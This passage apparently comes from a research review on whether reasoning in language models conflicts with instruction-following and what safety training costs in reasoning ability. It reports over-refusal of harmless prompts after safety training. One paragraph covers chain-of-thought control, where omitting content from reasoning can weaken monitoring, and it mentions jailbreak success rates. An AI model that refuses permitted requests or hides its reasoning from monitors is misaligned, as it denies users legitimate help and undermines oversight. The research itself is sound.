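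This reward affected obedience even though it has nothing to do with word limits or commas. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN-Merging*, point to a likely reason. If a reasoning model fails to produce the marker that closes its chain of thought, its reasoning can run into its answer, and the extra text can break a length limit that the answer alone would have met. Some of the gain in obedience may therefore come from properly separating the reasoning from the answer.

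This experiment also had little ability to detect falls in obedience. Of the 16 trained models, 12 ended with hard accuracy between 7 and 9 per cent. An answer can satisfy some constraints, such as a ban on particular words, by accident, so these scores may be close to what a model would score if it ignored the instructions entirely.

For the length cap, Fu and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B under four different limits.

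| Maximum length in training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1k tokens | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2k tokens | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4k tokens | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8k tokens | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

Fu and colleagues see a clear trend in which a longer limit improves mathematics and reduces obedience. The results at the ends of the range support this. The shortest limit lowered the mathematics score by 7.4 points relative to the original model and raised hard accuracy by 1.9 points, a loss of 3.9 points for each point gained.

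The trade-off mostly disappears at the middle limits, and developers face a real choice only when the limit drops to 1k. The model with the 4k limit beat the one with the 8k limit on all three scores, so a developer choosing among these versions would have no reason to pick 8k. Compared with the original model, the 4k version scored 3.9 points higher in mathematics and obeyed one fewer of the 420 prompts, though its soft accuracy was 0.75 points lower.

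### Constraints that get in the way of the mathematics

Some of the loss may come from constraints that make mathematics awkward to write, such as the ban on commas. Fu and colleagues checked by hand for constraints that contradicted the problem, but a constraint can make a solution harder to write without contradicting the problem. For example, a model limited to capital letters can't call an angle A and the opposite side a, as geometry textbooks do, and it can't use the lower-case commands that typeset fractions and roots.

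Grading makes this worse because MathIF counts an answer as correct only if it matches the key exactly, so a model that solves the problem but writes the result in unusual notation could be marked wrong. Fu and colleagues broke down the results of four models by problem source and found that constraints reduced correctness proportionally more on GSM8K than on AIME. They take this as a sign that the trade-off exists at every level of difficulty. The result would also fit a problem with writing or grading the answer, since a lack of reasoning ability should reduce correctness more on AIME's competition problems than on GSM8K's primary-school arithmetic.

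Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, designed an experiment that avoids impossible constraints. They kept only the problems that a model had solved, derived five constraints from its correct solution to each, and gave it the problem again with those constraints attached. For example, if the solution contained 120 words and the term "equation", the constraints might require that length and that term. The model had therefore already satisfied the constraints while getting the right answer.

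Models still failed some of the problems. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 96.7 per cent of its correct answers, Qwen3-32B kept 91.3 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which also had one of the largest losses on MathIF, kept 75.2 per cent. Obstructive constraints therefore cannot explain the whole effect.

These percentages exaggerate the effect of the constraints. A model solves some problems partly by luck, and any rewording will make it fail a few of them. Qi and colleagues tested six models on paraphrases of the problems that were as long as the constrained versions but had no constraints. Qwen3-32B kept 95.5 per cent of its correct answers on the paraphrases, so about half of its apparent loss occurred without any constraint. Qi and colleagues call the drop on paraphrases negligible. Subtracting it still leaves a loss of 2.9 to 8.0 points across the six models, well below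 the headline figures.

In mathematics, the type of constraint made little difference. When Qi and colleagues applied one constraint at a time, models kept 87.5 per cent of their correct answers under length constraints and 90.4 per cent under constraints on the method of solution. They also read 50 failures and found that some models had reasoned badly, while others had reached the right solution but presented it wrongly, for example by leaving out a unit. In mathematics, models that wrote a chain of thought often made this presentation mistake. A benchmark like MathIF would count it as lost capability, even though the model had solved the problem.

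### Whether the trade-off is inherent

To support their view of an inherent trade-off, Fu and colleagues sorted answers by whether they were correct and whether they obeyed every constraint. Few answers met both criteria, with a share of 8.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The researchers infer that models often sacrifice one aim for the other.

The inference doesn't follow, because two uncommon things will rarely happen together even if they are unrelated. This model got 36.4 per cent of its answers right and fully obeyed 22.1 per cent of prompts. If the two were independent, 8.1 per cent of answers would be both correct and fully obedient, slightly less than the actual share. Of its fully obedient answers, 40 per cent were correct, compared with 35 per cent of the rest. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B shows the same pattern, at 54 and 52 per cent.

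The sorted answers don't support the idea that obedience reduces accuracy, but they don't prove that it is harmless. Models are both more accurate and more obedient on easy problems, which could hide a conflict between the two on each individual problem. A fair test would compare many answers to the same problem with the same constraints.

If correctness and obedience are roughly independent, we can estimate how repeating the constraint changed the share of answers that were both correct and fully obedient. That share would have risen from about 31 to 38 per cent for Qwen3-32B, but fallen from 5.4 to 4.8 per cent for DeepSeek's 1.5B model and from 7.0 to 4.4 per cent for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. Correctness fell in all three models, but by this estimate the repetition was still worthwhile in one of them for a user who needs both.

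The best evidence against an inherent trade-off comes from methods that raise obedience without the loss. Huang and colleagues combined the weights of a reasoning model with those of an instruction-tuned model built from the same base. They took the difference between the instruction-tuned weights and the base weights, and removed the part that would alter the reasoning model's behaviour at the markers around its chain of thought. They then added the remainder:

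θ = θ_R + Σ α_k Δ_k

where θ_R is the reasoning model, Δ_k is the filtered difference in component k, and α_k sets how much of it to add. They chose larger values of α_k for components that attend strongly to the instruction when writing the parts of the answer it governs. On four instruction-following benchmarks, the combined model followed instructions substantially better than the original reasoning model, and it kept its performance on nine benchmarks of reasoning and general ability.

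Huang and colleagues had expected the two sets of abilities to combine well because the weight changes from reasoning training and from instruction tuning are nearly orthogonal. This is weak evidence by itself, since most pairs of directions are nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions. The benchmark results are stronger evidence, and they suggest that the original reasoning model was below the Pareto frontier, so better training could have made it more obedient with little loss of reasoning ability.

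Reinforcement learning may do the same. *PARIF* (2026) describes a two-stage method that uses 26,000 instructions with varied constraints. It improved a 7B model's scores on six instruction-following tests by a relative average of 21 per cent. Its developers say the method improves the best achievable trade-off between instruction-following and reasoning. Further gains in obedience might still weaken reasoning. But Fu and colleagues measured losses in reasoning for particular models and rather crude interventions, and their results don't establish a minimum loss.

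### Three models and the question of a trend

The exchange rates don't rise or fall consistently with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, they are 2.1, 23 and 0.4. Without the unstable figure of 23, the larger model has the lower rate, but the two remaining models also differ in developer and training method. Any of these three differences could explain the gap.

The three models also started at different levels of obedience. Qwen3-32B rose from 44 to 59 per cent, while the other two stayed below 22. Capability loss was therefore not measured for all three models at any obedience level above 22 per cent. Qwen3-32B may also have made its early gains, which came with little capability loss, during its original training.

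The DeepSeek and Open-Reasoner-Zero models use Qwen2.5 weights, but other organisations trained them to reason, and both are much smaller than Qwen3-32B, so the experiment should not be treated as a comparison of Qwen2.5 with Qwen3.

MathIF does contain one closer pair, though only for the effect of adding constraints, because Fu and colleagues did not try the repeated constraint on QwQ-32B. Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, in March 2025 and Qwen3-32B a month later. With constraints added, QwQ-32B gave nine fewer correct answers out of 420 and Qwen3-32B gave eleven fewer, while their hard accuracy was 40.2 and 43.8 per cent respectively. The loss was almost the same for both models, but a month is a very short time in which to look for a trend.

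## Whether reasoning and instruction-following conflict within the same model

Even QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, the closest pair in the MathIF experiments, differ in training as well as in how well they follow instructions. Comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one is even less conclusive, because the two may differ in size, data, fine-tuning and age, and any of these could explain why one follows instructions better. Some recent models let the user switch reasoning on or off, so the same model can be compared in both modes.

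Alibaba trained Qwen3 to answer either with a chain of thought or directly, and a short signal in the prompt selects the mode. The weights and the task stay the same, so any systematic difference in how well the model follows instructions must come from the switch and from what the model writes because of it.

This kind of test measures how much worse a model follows instructions when it reasons, whereas most of the MathIF experiments measured the accuracy lost by following instructions. It also can't detect damage that reasoning training has done to the weights. If that training made a model worse at following instructions in both modes, both scores would be lower, but the difference between them could still be zero.

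### Asking a model to reason first

A tester can make the comparison roughly with any model by asking it to think step by step. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models this way on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, and ComplexBench, whose 1,150 instructions combine constraints that depend on one another. The preprint, which covers 15 models, reports that the request reduced instruction-following in 13 of 14 models on IFEval and in all of them on ComplexBench. The largest fall on IFEval was in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which satisfied 75.2 per cent of the constraints when it answered directly and 59.0 per cent when it reasoned first.

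Both runs use the same weights but different prompts. A request to reason is an extra instruction, which a small model may handle badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has its own reasoning mode, and its loss was much smaller. Li and colleagues found that its score fell from 90.6 to 90.2 per cent on IFEval and from 69.8 to 69.0 on ComplexBench when the mode was turned on. They also compared DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but they acknowledge that the two models have different weights.

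They then read the answers in which reasoning had changed the outcome. Reasoning helped models meet awkward requirements about words and letters, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model planned the content of its answer and neglected a simple rule, or added a helpful explanation that broke one. For instance, a model told to write only in a foreign language might add an English translation.

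Li and colleagues suspected that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the constraints. Attention is a set of numerical weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The researchers averaged the weights on the constraint tokens while the model wrote its answer. The average was usually lower when the model had reasoned first, and in the model they plotted, it fell further when reasoning had led to a broken constraint. This is a correlation, and the same study found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and how well models followed the constraints. Fu and colleagues found one on MathIF, so the distance between instruction and answer may matter more in long mathematical solutions than in the everyday writing tasks of IFEval.

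### The constraints that reasoning helps and those it breaks

Senthil Kumar (2026) ran the cleaner test in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, giving five Qwen3 models the IFEval prompts with built-in thinking switched on and off. The scoring program checked only the final answer, and a prompt passed if the answer satisfied every constraint.

| Qwen3 model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Change in points | Prompts gained | Prompts lost |
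|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 62.48% | 58.96% | −3.52 | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| 4B | 73.01% | 70.61% | −2.40 | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| 8B | 75.05% | 73.75% | −1.30 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| 14B | 76.52% | 75.97% | −0.55 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| 32B | 76.16% | 73.94% | −2.22 | 4.6% | 6.8% |

With reasoning on, pass rates fell by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, but between 10 and 20 per cent of prompts changed outcome. Of the 541 prompts, the 14B model failed 29 that it had passed with reasoning off and passed 26 that it had failed, a net loss of three. The 1.7B model had the largest net loss, with 64 prompts lost and 45 gained, but even this falls just short of statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. The evidence for an overall loss is mainly that all five models moved in the same direction, but they share a developer and a set of prompts, so their results are not independent.

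Some prompts would change outcome after almost any alteration to the input, as they did when Qi and colleagues merely paraphrased mathematics problems. Here, though, the changes depended on the type of constraint. Reasoning helped with five types that require the model to keep count or coordinate across the whole answer:

- the total number of words
- how often a given letter appears
- the number of highlighted sections
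- the number of placeholders
- a set number of paragraphs, one of which must start with a given word

Reasoning lowered pass rates on nine types of constraint that demand an exact form: writing entirely in capitals, writing entirely in lower case, avoiding commas, putting the answer in quotation marks, ending with a fixed phrase, repeating the prompt word for word, separating two responses with a set marker, adding a postscript and using a required language. Pass rates rose by 5.3 points on the constraints that need planning and fell by 8.5 points on those that need precision. The other eleven types showed no consistent change.

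Senthil Kumar chose these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the contrast within Qwen3 partly reflects that choice. Applying the same groups to four of Tencent's Hunyuan models was a fairer test. Reasoning raised their pass rates by 10.6 to 20.1 points on the planning group and lowered them by 5.3 to 9.6 points on the precision group. The groups are not a perfect guide for every model, since Li and colleagues report that reasoning helps models put quotation marks around the answer.

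The overall effect was the opposite in Hunyuan, where three of the four models passed more prompts with reasoning on, by 1.5 to 3.3 points, and the fourth passed the same number. The result can also reverse within Qwen3 when the language changes. *IndicIFEval* (2026), a similar benchmark in 14 Indian languages, reports that switching reasoning on raised Qwen3's accuracy by about five to eight points. It is therefore too general to say that reasoning harms instruction-following, even for a single set of weights. A benchmark with more word-count instructions and fewer comma bans would have made reasoning look better in both families.

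Longer answers explain much of the loss in precision, because each extra sentence is another chance to use a forbidden comma. When Senthil Kumar kept only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss on the precision group shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. The 2-point figure may be an underestimate, since the filter also discards the cases in which reasoning changed the answer most. The gain on the planning group was almost unchanged.

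Part of the remaining problem seems to start before the model writes any reasoning. Senthil Kumar studied precision constraints that a model broke only with reasoning on. The experiment replaced some of the model's internal activity, as it read the prompt, with a recording from the run with reasoning off. At least one such replacement repaired 52 per cent of these failures. The reverse experiment, on planning constraints that the model satisfied only with reasoning on, repaired 31 per cent. The lower rate fits the idea that planning benefits more from the written reasoning.

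Qwen3 users can switch reasoning off to try to make the model follow instructions better. In English, this would recover at most 3.5 points of instruction-following on this benchmark, and users would lose the benefits of reasoning for planning and mathematics.

### What a ranking of different models can't separate

Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning in *The Instruction Gap*, which compared 13 model configurations. Each configuration acted as a company's support assistant and answered 600 real queries under detailed rules about scope, format, tone and procedure. GPT-5, a reasoning model, had the fewest violations, with 660, followed by GPT-5-mini with 700. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most, with 1,330.

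Tripathi and colleagues' ranking only partly supports their conclusions that reasoning significantly improves instruction-following and that reasoning models consistently did better. Claude Sonnet 4, with its reasoning mode off, came third with 731 violations, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, broke fewer rules than the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5, which came first, is also newer than most of the others and was trained differently, so its lead could come from reasoning, better instruction data, a stronger underlying model or all three. The ranking doesn't separate these explanations, but it does show that strong reasoning and comparatively good instruction-following can coexist in one model.

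Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only model tested both with and without reasoning. Its violations fell from 1,202 to 1,094 with reasoning on, a drop of 9 per cent. The reasoning version also declined to answer more often, in 15 per cent of cases instead of 11, and a short reply saying it lacks the information gives it fewer chances to break rules. If each of the 24 or so extra non-answers avoided the average of two violations, they would account for less than half of the improvement. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models tested. That is a reason for some caution about its third place, but it wouldn't obviously favour either version of Gemini.

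The Gemini result agrees with Hunyuan's and disagrees with Qwen3's in English. In all these comparisons between reasoning on and off, the net effect is modest, and its direction varies with the model and the task. That variation would be hard to explain if reasoning and instruction-following were deeply in conflict.

### Rewarding obedience along with correctness

Training may explain more of models' failures to follow instructions than reasoning itself does. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) mathematically analyses reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. Under such a reward, a correct answer that ignores the user's length limit scores the same as one that respects it, so both are optimal.

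Xu's central result concerns what happens when the reward changes slightly. Let Q be the total future reward that a model can expect after each possible action if it then acts optimally. For two reward functions R₁ and R₂,

‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ ≤ ‖R₁ − R₂‖ / (1 − γ)

where ‖·‖ is the largest difference over all situations and actions, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. A small change in the reward therefore changes these values only slightly. But the best action can change completely, because a tiny bonus is enough to break a tie. Adding a small reward for following instructions could in principle turn a model that ignores them into one that obeys, at no cost to correctness.

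The argument depends on a tie between obeying the constraint and ignoring it. Suppose a model would solve a problem with probability 0.70 if it ignored the constraint and 0.65 if it obeyed, and that it receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus a bonus b for obeying. Obeying then yields more reward on average only if b exceeds 0.05. A bonus of 0.10 would make the model obey and lose five points of accuracy, while a bonus of 0.01 would not. The bonus thus sets how much accuracy a model can lose by obeying and still receive more reward. Fu and colleagues gave a bonus of only 0.1 for marking off the reasoning, yet mathematics scores were lower in two of their four models. Either the tie was not exact or, as is common, training stopped well short of the optimum.

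Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, trained reasoning models with rewards for both correctness and following constraints, using separate prompts for each. The correctness reward applied to about 6,400 mathematics and science questions. The other prompts each had one to five constraints, and the reward was the average score across them. A program checked constraints such as valid formatting. A small model scored matters of style, having been trained on pairs of answers, one written with the constraint in the prompt and one without it. Training began with single constraints and added more, so that the model earned some reward from the start.

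The method raised the IFEval score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 61.7 to 71.7 and left its average on six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks at 52.0. Within that average, scores fell from 51.2 to 49.9 on the 2024 AIME competition and from 38.7 to 36.0 on the 2025 one, and rose from 69.5 to 71.9 on FOLIO, a test of logic. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so losses of this size could be chance, but a real loss would be most likely to appear in competition mathematics. The group's later paper, *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), reports IFEval gains of 7.4 to 16.5 points across four reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters. It also acknowledges that scores on some general benchmarks fell and that improving either reasoning or instruction-following often weakens the other.

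Huang and colleagues, who merge the weights of a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned one, began with the same 7B model. They also fine-tuned it on the small datasets they had used to guide the merge.

| Intervention on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | IFEval | Average on reasoning and general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards (Ren and colleagues) | 61.7 → 71.7 | 52.0 → 52.0 |
| Merging (Huang and colleagues) | 55.5 → 63.2 | 51.0 → 55.6 |
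| Supervised fine-tuning (Huang and colleagues) | 55.5 → 62.5 | 51.0 → 49.5 |

The two groups used different reasoning tests, and their starting scores on IFEval differ by six points for the same model weights. Li and colleagues measured only 30.9 per cent for this model, even though their scoring gives credit for partly obeyed prompts. The changes within each study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two.

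Fine-tuning and merging raised IFEval scores by similar amounts, but fine-tuning lowered the reasoning average and merging raised it. IFEval overstates both gains because Huang and colleagues built their instruction data from IFEval prompts. On their three other instruction-following tests, merging improved every score, while fine-tuning lowered two. Fine-tuning lost about 0.2 points of capability for each point gained on IFEval, or about 1.6 for each point gained on the average of all four tests.

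Huang and colleagues surprisingly raised the model's mathematics score from 64.8 to 68.8 by merging it with an instruction-tuned model that scored only 47.3. They suggest that following instructions better improves the chain of thought. Their measurements fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that part of the gain may come from the model correctly reporting solutions it could already find. When a language model graded the answers on the 2025 AIME problems, the internal coherence of the reasoning hadn't changed after merging, but the final answers matched the reasoning better.

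On MathIF, merging raised hard accuracy from 25.9 to 35.1 per cent and correctness from 53.8 to 54.8 per cent. The share of answers that were correct and followed every constraint rose from 12.6 to 20.5 per cent. This is direct evidence that this model could follow constraints considerably better without solving fewer of the same problems. Repeating the constraint had failed to achieve this in another small DeepSeek model.

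The effect of reasoning also depends on its content. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that ordinary chains of thought do harm because they merely paraphrase the instructions. Its reinforcement learning method rewards reasoning that leads to compliance, and improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 11.74 per cent across seven benchmarks. Li and colleagues found a similar benefit without training when they asked models to review their reasoning and answer and correct any faults. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied 63.6 per cent of IFEval constraints when it answered directly, 57.7 per cent after ordinary reasoning and 74.3 per cent after this review. The review required a second pass through the model and made some of the weakest models worse.

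### Instructions about the reasoning itself

The constraints discussed so far apply to the final answer. Users can also constrain the chain of thought, for example by asking a model to reason in French or to stay under a certain length, but reasoning models follow these instructions very poorly. In a research note published in April 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Kei Nishimura-Gasparian tested how easily training changes this. The training examples were chains of thought from four open models, edited to comply with an instruction about capitals, commas, language, length or format.

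Training on only 240 examples per model raised average compliance on a separate set of tests from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent. One instruction appeared in similar form in both the training and test sets, and without it the gain was 5.0 points instead of 5.9. The effect on answer accuracy was mixed, so these experiments don't establish a consistent capability cost. Nishimura-Gasparian thinks the ability was already latent in the models, since so little training brought it out. Compliance has also risen between releases for unclear reasons, from 2.6 per cent in GPT-5 to 6.0 in GPT-5.1 and 15.4 in GPT-5.2.

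More control of this kind is not always safer. Developers monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, which works only if the text is informative about what the model is doing. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) therefore treats the ability to control them as undesirable, and finds that it is weaker in models with more reinforcement learning and stronger in larger ones. By contrast, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues hold in *ReasonIF* that models which follow instructions while reasoning are more transparent. The effect on monitoring may depend on the type of control. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports that the ability to leave content out of the reasoning is sometimes associated with weaker monitoring, while the ability to add content or change its style is mostly associated with better monitoring. Nishimura-Gasparian did not test whether the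 extra training made the models harder to monitor, so its effect on safety is unknown.

### Whether lost reasoning is erased or suppressed

When instruction training lowers a reasoning score, the model may have lost the ability or merely stopped using it. The difference matters for the capability cost because a developer can restore an unused ability far more easily than a lost one.

In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) began with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved about 95 per cent of a set of competition problems when made to reason. Sheikh trained versions of it on the model's own correct solutions, keeping the original weights fixed and adjusting only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The "drilled" version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the "once-trained" version on 4,480 solutions once each. Both still solved about 95 per cent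 of the problems.

Sheikh then continued training both adapters on ordinary instructions unrelated to mathematics. After one pass through 8,544 of them, the drilled model's score had fallen from 95.4 to 86.0 per cent, while the once-trained model's had not dropped. In a harsher test, Sheikh made only 20 updates to each adapter, but at three times the learning rate, so that each update changed the weights more. The drilled model fell to 59.3 per cent, while the once-trained model stayed at 94.7.

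Five updates of reasoning training then closed 98 per cent of the gap between them. Those updates used mathematics problems, so they might have retaught the skill. Sheikh therefore trained the damaged model on reasoning about everyday requests, with almost no mathematics, and twenty updates again closed 98 per cent of the gap. The model had kept its mathematical ability but no longer reasoned through to the end. Appending "Wait" when it stopped too soon recovered only 41 per cent of the loss, so a test using only prompting would have made the damage look much more permanent.

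The measured damage also depends on whether the tester forces the models to reason. After the harsher test, neither model began a chain of thought by itself. The drilled model scored 9.7 points below the once-trained one when both answered freely, and 35.4 points below it when Sheikh forced both to reason. The free-answer scores hid most of the damage to the drilled model because the once-trained model could still reason well but was not doing so.

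These results apply to a fairly narrow case. Only models trained many times on the same solutions showed this loss. A third version, trained equally often on the drilled model's 579 problems but with a new solution each time, did not. The loss also ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across repetitions of the harsher test. In addition, the base model could already solve the problems. When Sheikh taught it a new skill, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7, the harsher instruction training erased that skill however the model had learned it.

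Sheikh tested mathematics and arithmetic, but did not measure how well the models followed instructions. The five repairing updates may therefore have partly undone any gains in obedience from the instruction training. If so, restoring that obedience would bring back part of the capability loss. Mixing old and new training data may avoid the problem. When the drilled model's original solutions made up 6.25 per cent of each batch in the harsher test, it kept 91.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.3 per cent without them.

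## Safety training of reasoning models and the reasoning it costs

Developers often teach a model to reason first and train it to refuse harmful requests afterwards. The second stage resembles the instruction training in Sheikh's experiments, since a model that has just learned to write long chains of thought now practises much shorter replies. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured what this does to three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who merged model weights.)

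### Losing refusals and restoring them

Different groups trained the same instruction-tuned Qwen model to reason, producing s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. Huang and colleagues gave the original and each of the three reasoning models 1,000 harmful prompts and had a moderation model count the harmful answers. The original gave harmful answers 16.7 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for s1.1, 50.7 per cent for the DeepSeek model and 29.5 per cent for LIMO. The models that had gained most on GPQA, the science test, also gave the most harmful answers, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

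The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of each model in five passes over 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies. They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every reply has the same kind of short, fixed thinking followed by a refusal. For SafeChain, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote long chains of thought in which it considers the request.

| Model | Measure | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
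|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | AIME 2024 | 40.00 | 13.33 | 30.00 |
| | GPQA | 58.59 | 35.35 | 51.52 |
| | MATH-500 | 91.60 | 48.80 | 87.40 |
| | Harmful answers | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek 32B | GPQA | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 |
| | Harmful answers | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | GPQA | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 |
| | Harmful answers | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's average score on the three reasoning tests by 30.9 points to 32.5, below the 40.8 of the Qwen model, which had no reasoning training. The DeepSeek model lost 15.2 points on GPQA and ended with the same score as the Qwen model, so about ten minutes of safety training erased the entire gain from reasoning training on that test.

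SafeChain reduced reasoning less than DirectRefusal did, but it also reduced harmful answers less. On s1.1-32B, reasoning fell by 0.24 points for each point by which harmful answers fell, against 0.52 for DirectRefusal. SafeChain's ratio may be lower only because it stopped at a smaller safety gain, and the first gains in safety reduce reasoning the least. On LIMO-32B, reasoning fell by eight points with SafeChain, and harmful answers rose slightly.

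Some of the prompts are fairly mild. One asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The original s1.1-32B reasons at length and answers correctly. After training on SafeChain, the model still tries to answer but gets the word wrong.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. However, they tested only one way of doing the safety training, and DirectRefusal teaches a model to think very briefly as well as to refuse. Training a control model on equally brief answers to harmless questions would show how much of the loss comes from brevity.

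### Changing the weights less freely

By July 2025, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, had a way to avoid most of the loss while still training on DirectRefusal. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains an adapter that adds a restricted change to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α / r) BA

B has only r columns and A only r rows, and α sets the size of the change. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning can adjust all 25 million entries, while LoRA with r = 1 has 10,000 adjustable numbers.

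Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on three of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but lowered their reasoning scores, as before. LoRA with r = 1 made them about as safe and kept their scores close to the originals on mathematics, science and coding. The 14B model scored slightly lower in coding and the 8B model slightly lower on AIME, while the 7B model improved on some tests. The researchers measured safety by whether the models refused plainly worded harmful requests. They left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a request to get past a model's refusals.

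*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in models that don't reason at length. Full fine-tuning on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe replies cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 71.2 to 60.4, while LoRA on the same data cut it only to 70.2. LoRA was slightly less effective at preventing jailbreaks. Those from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 40 per cent of the time before training, 0.05 per cent after full fine-tuning and 7.8 per cent after LoRA.

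In the same experiments, full fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 54.5 to 9.3. Guessing among four options would score about 25, so forgetting alone can't explain the drop. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model often refused harmless questions, so over-refusal looked like lost knowledge in the MMLU score.

The two LoRA papers disagree about which models the method works on. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found it ineffective for an instruction-tuned model, while Mou and colleagues had success with that kind of model. The papers used different data and measured different abilities, and neither settles the question. Mou and colleagues attribute their result to safety changes that point in directions the original weights hardly use. LoRA moved the weights further than full fine-tuning did in most layers, so smaller changes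 don't explain the result.

### Training text unlike the model's own

Training on SafeChain lowered the 32B DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only one point. Huang and colleagues suspected that this was because another DeepSeek model had written the training text, which may therefore have resembled what the 32B model would have written itself. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) generalized this guess in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, arguing that safety training harms reasoning because it makes a model imitate text unlike its own.

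The proposed remedy, DGR, has the model rewrite the safety data before training on it. The model rewrites each chain of thought and each answer separately, in its own words. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, a filter replaces it with the original text. The model then undergoes ordinary fine-tuning on the resulting data.

Xie and colleagues tested DGR mainly on s1.1-7B, which averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests. Fine-tuning on the original DirectRefusal data reduced this average to 18.5, while fine-tuning on the rewritten data reduced it to 48.7, a loss of about 9 points. The average safety score rose from 38.3 to 99.5 with the original data and to 96.3 with the rewritten data. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, another safety dataset of about 1,000 examples. The reasoning average after training was 40.7 with the original STAR-1 data and 44.1 with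 the rewritten data, which is still a loss of about 14 points.

Two experiments tested the explanation by comparing each trained model's answers on MATH-500 with the original model's, using overlap in wording and similarity in meaning. In the first, as the number of unrewritten examples rose from 100 to 600, the answers became less similar to the original model's and accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 per cent. In the second, which used 600 examples throughout, similarity recovered on most measures as the rewritten share rose from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent.

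Xie and colleagues call this a correlation between distribution shift and lost reasoning. The direction is clear in both experiments, but the measure of shift makes some correlation almost inevitable. It compares mathematics answers after training, and a model that has stopped solving problems will write different answers from one that still solves them. Measuring how unlikely the safety data are under the model before training would avoid this circularity.

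The second experiment is better evidence because it changes the training text directly. But rewriting makes the text more varied as well as more familiar, because it replaces DirectRefusal's fixed thinking. Variety may matter too, since in Sheikh's experiments varied solutions protected a model that became fragile when trained on repeated ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained on the same unfamiliar text using LoRA, with little loss of reasoning ability, so unfamiliar text seems to do the most damage when training can change all the weights.

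The size of the loss also seems uncertain. Both experiments included training on 600 unrewritten examples, but accuracy was 16.4 per cent in one and 29.0 per cent in the other. The test setup may also miss correct answers. Xie and colleagues reported a score of 19.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, while Mou and colleagues measured 71.2. If the grading overlooks answers in an unexpected form, some of s1.1-7B's fall from 81.4 to 10.2 on MATH-500 may reflect a change in how the model presents its answers.

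Much of the loss in reasoning may be unnecessary. Training on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the 7B model's safety score from 38.3 to 89.3, and ten from STAR-1 raised it to 98.2, so the model apparently already had the ability to refuse. But ten examples didn't teach it when to refuse. After training on the ten from STAR-1, the share of harmless but alarming-looking XSTest prompts it answered fell from 100 to 30 per cent.

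### Correcting the model's own answers

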